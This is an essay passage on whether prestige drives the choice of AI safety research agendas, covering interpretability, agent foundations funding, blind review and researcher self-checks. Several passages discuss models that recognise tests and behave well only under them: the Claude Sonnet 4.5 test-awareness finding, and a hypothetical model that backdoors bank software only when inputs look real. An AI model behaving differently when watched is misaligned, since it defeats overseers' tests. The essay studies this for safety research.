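Hendrycks and Hiscott think this record should decide how much attention the agenda gets. They give plenty of evidence about the record, but none for the charge that Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers are responsible for the agenda's popularity. They also suggest that it is popular because it attracts mathematically minded people who like neat answers. If so, its followers chose it to suit their own taste rather than to imitate others.

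Their list of failures is also a little unfair because it includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from those maps, which were already attracting criticism. Hendrycks also has a competing agenda to promote, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons at once.

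In a talk that December, Nanda gave DeepMind's reasons for changing direction (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). His team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders score better on measures such as how well they could reconstruct a model's activity. He doesn't think he learned much from this. The team then tested the autoencoders on practical tasks to find out what they were good for. They did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

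Nanda was more impressed by a success with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was often aware that it was being tested. Researchers measured how its internal activity differed between a prompt saying it was in a test and one saying it was talking to a real user. By subtracting this difference, they could make the model less aware of the test and examine its behaviour again. Nanda pointed out that none of the field's ambitious attempts at complete understanding had contributed to this.

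Nanda's team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future systems, finds a related task it can measure today, and uses that task to check whether its research is making progress. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they are supposed to look for a test of whether they have found anything true and useful. Nanda calls this approach *pragmatic interpretability*.

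Many groups rushed to use a technique that a prestigious company had made popular, and one of them, DeepMind, discovered its limits within about two years. This gives some support to the view that copying does little harm. But the researchers who corrected the mistake were themselves prominent, so the episode doesn't show that the field would have listened to someone less well known.

### The field in late 2026

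*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a long survey of interpretability, credits the field with real progress in finding features and circuits and in changing how models behave. But it says many researchers have assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and it describes this assumption as "largely untested". It calls for tests of whether simpler methods would do the same jobs just as well.

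One of their examples shows why prestige would be a poor substitute for such tests. A team proposed an explanation of how small networks had learned to solve a kind of algebra problem. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete. This is how science should work, but anyone who had trusted the first explanation because it was careful and well argued would have been too confident in it.

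Barez and colleagues also worry that a partial analysis could make people wrongly believe that a model is safe. For example, researchers who find no circuit for deception may have looked in only 30 per cent of the model. Some of the newest interpretability tools don't yet clearly help automated systems investigate other models. But researchers have used a model's internal activity to detect hidden bad behaviour that ordinary tests missed.

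Saphra, several other academics from the older tradition and a researcher at Anthropic co-wrote the survey, so the two communities now at least write papers together. The survey identifies six research programmes within interpretability, which differ in their methods and in how much understanding they aim for. If everybody in the field simply copied Anthropic, there would probably be less disagreement about basic aims.

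So the agenda's prestige seems to have grown faster than the evidence that it makes AI safer. People weren't necessarily wrong to pursue it, because in 2021 nobody knew what the methods could do and someone had to find out.

### What would show imitation

Leo Gao disagrees with Nanda, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full reverse-engineering is still viable. Gao thinks that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and points to recent progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately explain a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe Gao as also arguing that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures.

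Gao also proposes ways to measure progress. If researchers claim to have found the circuit behind some behaviour, the circuit should produce the behaviour by itself, and the behaviour should fail without it. Gao admits that current tools fall well short of this standard. The graduate in Berkeley couldn't name a result that would count against interpretability, but somebody who accepts Gao's tests could name several.

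Giving good reasons for an agenda doesn't prove that they were the original motive for choosing it. A person might choose an agenda to impress a mentor and work out a sound defence of it later, but by then they have earned their conviction. It is also relevant that Nanda and Gao know much the same evidence and both hold respected positions, yet have drawn different conclusions.

Evidence of imitation would have to come from followers rather than leaders, and the timing of their decisions could provide some. DeepMind announced its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and Nanda set out his team's new approach at the start of December. If most of the researchers who abandoned sparse autoencoders did so in the spring, they were probably reacting to the results. If most waited until winter, they may have been following Nanda's lead, although the new arguments he had presented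 by then could also have persuaded them.

Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of imitation, because independent judgement should produce more varied ones. A hunter's admirers may copy his lucky charm along with his bow. Similarly, if many groups had kept improving their reconstruction scores in 2024 because Anthropic and DeepMind reported such scores, and couldn't say what a better score would achieve, that would look very much like imitation. Nobody seems to have compared groups' mistakes in this way, so the history of interpretability is compatible with a lot of imitation or with rather little.

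### Open Philanthropy and agent foundations

Ngo has nearly the reverse complaint about agent foundations, which he thinks is a good agenda that stayed small because it lacked prestige among people whose opinions should not have mattered so much. In the first of his 2026 retrospective posts, he argues that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) based the size of its early grants on how respectable the recipients looked to outsiders.

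Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was unconvinced when he first heard the arguments of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007. He later recalled that the most important fact about MIRI had been its "lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise". He changed his mind after prominent people responded well to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have learned from those eight years to give less weight to prestige and to fund the people who had been right all along.

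Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, which Ngo describes as partly a reward for MIRI taking the time to talk to the funder. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy gave roughly ten times as much to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, a well-known professor at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI.

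Open Philanthropy's grant announcements confirm the main sums, but they also give the period each grant covered. CHAI received $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. If MIRI's first grant was meant to last one year, CHAI's was only a little more than twice as large per year. In 2017, OpenAI received eight times as much as MIRI, and that gap doesn't shrink this way because both grants covered three years.

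OpenAI also accounts for most of the imbalance that year. MIRI received about 9 per cent of the roughly $44 million that Ngo lists, or about 27 per cent if OpenAI is left out. Prestige wasn't the only possible reason for the OpenAI grant. It gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, which he could hardly have got by giving the money to MIRI. There were also personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

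The clearest evidence for Ngo's explanation is therefore what people at Open Philanthropy wrote. Besides Karnofsky's remark, Ngo cites Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants and wrote in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo objects that this meant deferring to people who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously. But Dewey was also making the practical point that work AI researchers disliked would attract few of them to the field, whether or not they were right to dislike it.

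### Was MIRI a better bet?

Ngo's criticism is much stronger if MIRI deserved more money, and several commenters on the post doubted that it did. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, pointed out that MIRI had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai thought this plan was at least as bad a mistake as Karnofsky's, and said that more money in 2016 would have funded it.

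Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and had not clearly retracted it until much later, and that a former employee had described an attempt to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. Dai also acknowledged that MIRI had by then largely moved to a more limited version, an AI that would carry out a particular task. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if MIRI never got past that step, it would have produced some mathematics but no dangerous AI.

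The research has also done little for the AI systems that people use. One early contributor, whose work underlies a well-known result about cooperation between programs, wrote that agent foundations has little connection to these systems and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". This contributor helped create the agenda and still loves the work, so rivalry or ignorance is unlikely to explain the criticism.

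Another commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. It is hard to tell whether a subject is really messy or only looks messy because nobody understands it yet. That is a fair reason to keep a few people working on such theories, but people could use the same argument to defend almost any theoretical programme, however little it had produced.

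Ngo offers some evidence of merit. A logic professor told him that a 2013 paper by Christiano and others, on truth and probability, belongs in every logic textbook. MIRI also saw the importance of advanced AI long before most experts did. But noticing a danger early doesn't show that someone has found the right way to prevent it.

Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that readers could see him as promoting his own interests. But he was fairly dismissive of the agenda for his first five years in AI safety, and took it up only about two years before writing the post. He had already tried machine learning, philosophy, forecasting and governance, so he is unlikely to have chosen it by copying the first people he met in the field.

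### Prestige inside and outside the community

MIRI's founders were famous on LessWrong when most AI researchers thought they were eccentric. Someone choosing an agenda by prestige would have joined them or stayed away depending on whether they looked to the rationalist community or to academic machine learning. Both kinds of prestige misled people. By Ngo's account, Karnofsky discounted a good argument for eight years because the right experts hadn't endorsed it. Dai recalls criticising MIRI's plan for a self-improving AI when most of LessWrong supported it.

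The two kinds of prestige also diverged for interpretability. In August 2025, when it was among the most popular agendas in AI safety, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that everyone working on interpretability was used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Potts was writing for a meeting that Anthropic had helped to organise. A student could have gained respect at that meeting for a project that colleagues elsewhere dismissed.

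An endorsement is more informative when it comes from outside the agenda's existing admirers. Researchers in natural language processing had little affection for the mechanistic interpretability community, yet some of them began to use its idea of circuits. Their use of the idea is better evidence that circuits are useful than another paper by someone who trained with Olah's admirers. Their adoption of the word "mechanistic" is much weaker evidence, because people could use the word to attract grants and students without changing anything else.

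It is also unclear what kind of merit prestige should reflect. One senior researcher at Anthropic told Ngo that the best way to judge the company's progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. Ngo wants theories that will still hold for systems far more capable than today's. Agent foundations has achieved almost nothing by the Anthropic researcher's standard, while a crude trick with two prompts is a success. The trick may not matter much by Ngo's standard, and nobody will know for years whether the theories matter either.

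The move towards pragmatic interpretability could be another case of copying. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that between 30 and 60 full-time equivalents already worked on it, though some of them may have been doing similar work before it had a name. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* described the view as spreading and argued that it would reward the wrong research. If interpretability tools have to beat simple methods on today's tasks, the projects that survive may not be the ones that explain anything.

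Nanda's reasons are better than most, since his team tried the old approach for a year and reported where it failed. A researcher who changed direction after reading those results has learned from them. But a fellow who arrived in 2026 and repeats that ambitious interpretability is dead, because everyone at the office agrees, is in much the same position as one who arrived in 2023 and repeated that sparse autoencoders were the future.

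## What reduces the pressure, and how to test one's own conviction

A fellow who suspects they are only repeating the office's opinion of interpretability can't easily find out why they came to hold it, but they can find out in a day or two whether they understand it. Organisers and funders can also try to make approval matter less, for example by hiding the names on proposals.

### Drawing the whole problem

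Mapping out the alignment problem from end to end, as Daniel Filan suggested Alex Turner do, is a good first test. The map has to run from how developers build an AI system to how things go well or badly, and show where each known difficulty comes in.

Turner didn't know where some of the difficulties belonged, such as embedded agency, the puzzles that arise because an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers and let his picture improve naturally. He now calls this a rationalisation, because nobody ever feels ready to put all the pieces together. He thinks anyone who finds the exercise comfortable is deluded, unless somebody has already solved alignment.

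According to one list of common traps for new alignment researchers, people who skip this step can end up taking a project from a senior researcher without understanding how it helps with alignment as a whole, so they don't know what a solution would have to achieve. The list recommends that a few friends play a game in which they propose a solution to the entire problem, break it, patch it and break it again. The solutions will probably be bad, but the players learn which obstacles keep coming back.

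In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda said that safety people love asking how, concretely, a piece of work will lead to good outcomes, but that predicting the future is pretty hard. Much of anyone's answer will therefore be guesswork. Trying to answer is still useful if it shows researchers which guesses their project relies on.

### Four checks on one researcher

Suppose the graduate in Berkeley is looking for signs inside a model that it behaves well only because it has detected a test. In week six, they try Filan's exercise and three other checks: giving a concrete example of what they mean, naming a result that would change their mind, and stating the best objection the way someone who believes it would.

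In the graduate's first picture, researchers find the model's features and circuits and use them to verify that it is aligned, and then the company releases a safe model. The terms are correct, but they don't explain what the project is for. In a better version, a company trains a model that acquires a goal its developers didn't want. The model recognises tests and behaves well in them, so the usual tests miss the problem, but the graduate's tool detects that the model knows it is being tested. The company then has to trust the tool's result, delay the release, and retrain the model to remove the goal without just teaching it to evade the tool. The graduate can now see that the project covers only one of these steps, and that they have no idea how to do the retraining.

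Turner constantly asks other people and himself for examples. He once wrote an abstract sentence about how simple parts of a mind might bargain with one another, found he couldn't apply it to a particular case, and concluded that he didn't really know what he was talking about. The graduate might say, "Interpretability lets us audit a model's cognition for deceptive circuits," but that only restates the general claim.

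As a concrete example, the graduate could imagine a model that writes payment software for a bank. The software is secure when the account numbers are obviously made up, but contains a backdoor when they look real. The graduate finds a pattern of activity in the model that appears only with the made-up numbers, and suppresses it. The model then adds the backdoor during tests too, where engineers can catch it.

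A graduate who says "I'd change my mind if interpretability turned out not to work" hasn't described anything that anyone could observe. They could instead propose a contest that might change their mind. Another team would train ten models, give five of them a hidden goal, and ask two groups to identify the five. One group would use interpretability tools, and the other could only question the models.

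Suppose the graduate is 60 per cent sure that such tools can reliably catch hidden goals. They think the tools would win the contest with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.3 if it isn't. If the tools lose, the graduate's confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

A win should raise the graduate's confidence to 80 per cent. If they realise that a loss would not lower it, either the contest is a poor test or their confidence never depended on this kind of evidence.

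The graduate might state the objection as, "Some people think interpretability is too slow, but the field is making progress." Hendrycks wouldn't recognise this as his view. A fairer version is that any explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, and a dangerous model may misbehave only in those. The graduate can test their version by asking a critic whether it states their view accurately.

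A diligent graduate could learn all these answers from a mentor, so an unexpected question is a better test. A visitor might point out that made-up account numbers look odd, and that the pattern could be a reaction to odd numbers rather than to tests. A graduate who understands the example would want to know whether the pattern also appears with odd numbers that the model has good reason to think are real, while one who has memorised it will probably repeat that the tool detects awareness of tests.

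Doing well on the checks wouldn't show that interpretability is the best agenda. A graduate who does badly doesn't have to leave interpretability either, because they can still honestly say they are relying on their mentor's judgement.

### Does explaining make people less sure?

Explaining how a device works weakens the illusion of explanatory depth. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether explaining a policy also makes people's opinions of it less extreme. They asked 198 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax. After the participants explained how two of the policies work, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

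Of these participants, 87 also gave their opinion of the policies before and after explaining them. Their average distance from the neutral point fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3. In a second experiment, with 112 people, explaining a policy again moderated opinions, but listing reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. This suggested that asking people how something works, instead of why they believe in it, could be an easy way to reduce unearned conviction.

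Later studies have replicated the effect of explaining on felt understanding, but not its effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again felt they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their opinions were just as extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that opinions were more extreme when people explained the policies. These studies were much larger than the original ones, so it would be unwise to rely on explanation to moderate people's views.

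Feeling less sure that you understand something after trying to explain it may not reveal a particular gap in your understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing can make people feel they understand an unrelated thing less well. A graduate who has just failed to explain how a zip works might therefore feel less sure that they understand interpretability, without having found anything wrong with their account of it.

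An opinion about a flat tax depends partly on values, whereas "this tool would catch a deceptive model" is a prediction. People might therefore revise a prediction more readily than a policy opinion when they find they can't explain it, but nobody seems to have tested this on researchers. A graduate who finds a gap in their explanation should probably write down a new probability straight away, because they may otherwise admit the gap and stay as confident as before.

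There is better evidence that explaining helps people see through jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. People found circular explanations more satisfying when the explanations included technical terms such as "charged leptons", apparently because they assumed that the terms filled the gap. One of these circular explanations was, in effect, that some sweets give off light when crushed because someone crushes them. Invented terms also made circular explanations more satisfying.

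The effect shrank when people had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. This supports the visitor's questioning of the graduate. However, the participants were laypeople, while a fellow usually knows at least roughly what a circuit is. Newcomers who learn an agenda from a chatbot may need such questioning even more. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, reported that AI explanations increased their illusion of understanding.

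### Hiding authors' names

If researchers defer to famous people, hiding names should change how they judge the work. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested this at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers was judged by two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't, though a few papers received only three reviews. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and looked at what else predicted a favourable review from those who saw the names.

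| Paper has an author who is | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | A 25 per cent chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| famous in the field | 1.63 | 35 per cent |
| at a top university | 1.58 | 35 per cent |
| at a top company | 2.10 | 41 per cent |

These figures may overstate the bias. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors wrote better papers, some of the quality not captured by the scores would look like favouritism. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions. The two groups of reviewers may therefore have differed in what they knew about a paper's subject.

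*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal* (Uchida, 2025) avoided the second problem by assigning papers at random, at a neuroscience conference with 657 submissions and 245 reviewers. Hiding names cut the score gap between students and more senior authors by over 60 per cent, and between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions by about 30 per cent. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have accepted had done about as well as the others in citations and publication. So seeing names influenced reviewers without noticeably helping them pick better work.

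Other results are less encouraging. Pleskac and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, compared the two methods on 530 conference submissions and found that only 40 per cent of the top-rated ones overlapped, partly because reviewers are inconsistent under either method. *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes another leading computer science conference, where the least prestigious third of research groups gained nothing when reviewers couldn't see names.

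Reviewers at that conference also disagreed more when they couldn't see authors' names. The study treats this as a loss of reliability. But if reviewers had agreed partly because they recognised the same famous names, some of their agreement wasn't independent evidence of quality.

Blind review would be difficult in AI safety. Tomkins and Heavlin (2017), in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, warn that it may not work where experts already know one another's long-running research agendas. Agent foundations has so few researchers that a reviewer could often guess who wrote a proposal. Hiding names also doesn't hide an agenda's prestige, since a reviewer who admires interpretability will recognise an interpretability proposal from its first paragraph.

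### Judging proposals side by side

A LessWrong contributor suggested competitions for anonymous alignment proposals. Assessors would compare two proposals at a time, going through a list of possible safety problems and deciding which proposal dealt with each one better. The contributor hoped that winners would gain status, giving people who wanted status a reason to do good work.

Comparing two proposals against a list of problems has an advantage over giving each an overall score, because an assessor who prefers the fashionable proposal has to say where it is better. It would work badly if everyone who drew up the list worked on the same agenda. A list by interpretability researchers might include "how would you find a hidden goal?" and leave out "how would you train a model not to have one?" Organisers could ask critics of each proposal to add problems, and have somebody rewrite both proposals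 in plain language. The assessors could still all be wrong in the same way, and the competition wouldn't reveal that.

### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month programme at the AI safety company Conjecture, to produce researchers with agendas radically different from the existing ones. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that person's way of seeing the problem, and then find it hard to explore anything very different.

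Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi, wrote them up and tried again. Shimi acted as a generalist who looked for strengths and weaknesses in any approach. He also worried that constant judgement would make participants anxious, so he planned to evaluate them only during selection and after the programme.

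The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for their stipends, travel and housing.

Refine failed to meet its own target. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored it zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The five had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

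Shimi blamed the recruitment and the teaching. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. He also wished he had made participants build a detailed model of alignment early on and look for as many flaws in it as possible. The preparatory reading may not have helped either. It consisted of essays by five prominent alignment researchers, including Christiano and Wentworth, so although the participants had no specialist mentor, they still started from the views of people who might have mentored them.

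Somebody who knew the programme thought Shimi's verdict was too harsh, because even a perfect programme would rarely produce a new direction in three months. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of founding a radically new agenda, five participants would produce none 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Refine is therefore weak evidence about whether mentors make newcomers think alike, though it does suggest that removing the mentor isn't enough to make new agendas common.

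Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new approaches. He thought it passed the hard questions to the next generation, which made less sense if little time was left. He decided to work on those questions himself and planned no further cohorts.

### Telling people that nobody is judging them

AFFINE, a month-long seminar with thirty participants in 2026, tried something similar. The organisers thought that funding and status push newcomers towards work that others can easily evaluate, so they told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

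The organisers solved the problem by saying they wanted ambitious theoretical work and nothing empirical. This probably made the participants less anxious, but it gave them a new preference to satisfy. A participant who thought experiments were more useful would have had good reason to keep quiet. A programme that rewarded disagreement could have the same problem, with fellows learning which objections the organisers liked. Nanda's experience of pressure to have an inside view suggests people will imitate independence if others admire it.

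Organisers can make this harder by rewarding something that is difficult to fake, such as an objection that leads a researcher to change an experiment. AFFINE had participants teach one another, using an app where they listed topics they could explain and anyone could book a session. People who teach a topic have to produce their own explanation and face follow-up questions, both of which weakened the effect of jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

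Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. The rating doesn't show that they thought more independently, which the organisers admit they couldn't measure.

### Talking about status

One reader of the anonymised Berkeley accounts had seen or experienced many of the situations in them, but thought that drawing attention to status could make things worse. The reader felt that people in the community already talk about status too much, and that insecure newcomers use the idea to hurt themselves. Brutus may be an example, because his fear of pursuing prestige has become another thing for him to worry about.

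The four checks avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to examine their motives. The graduate can find that they have no concrete example without deciding whether they joined the agenda to impress somebody.

Friends outside the field may also help. Another reader felt lazy and stupid for some time after moving to the Bay Area. At the wedding of a friend from outside the community, they were obviously the most ambitious person there, and they realised they had surrounded themselves with unusually clever and driven people. They have been much calmer about status since. Fang, one of the people interviewed in Berkeley, found it hard to ask whether effective altruism does harm because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it. He was trying to make friends elsewhere so that he could face the question. These are only two accounts, but they fit the idea that people find it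 easier to disagree when they wouldn't lose all their friends by doing so.

### The cost in time

Building one's own view takes time, and many people in the field think there is little left. Six months of reading is 5 per cent of the remaining time for someone who expects AI to surpass human researchers in ten years, but 25 per cent for someone who expects it in two. Rohin Shah needed months to form his views, so the second person might reasonably choose to trust a mentor and start work.

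Recent advice from mentors favours starting quickly. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing small projects of one to five days each. A recent graduate asked in the comments how long to spend choosing between agendas first. The question matters because someone who begins with interpretability and enjoys it may never seriously compare it with anything else.

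AFFINE's organisers draw the opposite conclusion from fast progress. They think people should spend more time working out which problems matter, because they expect AI to keep improving faster at well-specified problems than at this. They also run a seminar that teaches this skill. AI may improve at choosing problems sooner than they expect.

A newcomer can try the four checks without settling this argument first. Two days spent on them would be about 3 per cent of a twelve-week fellowship.
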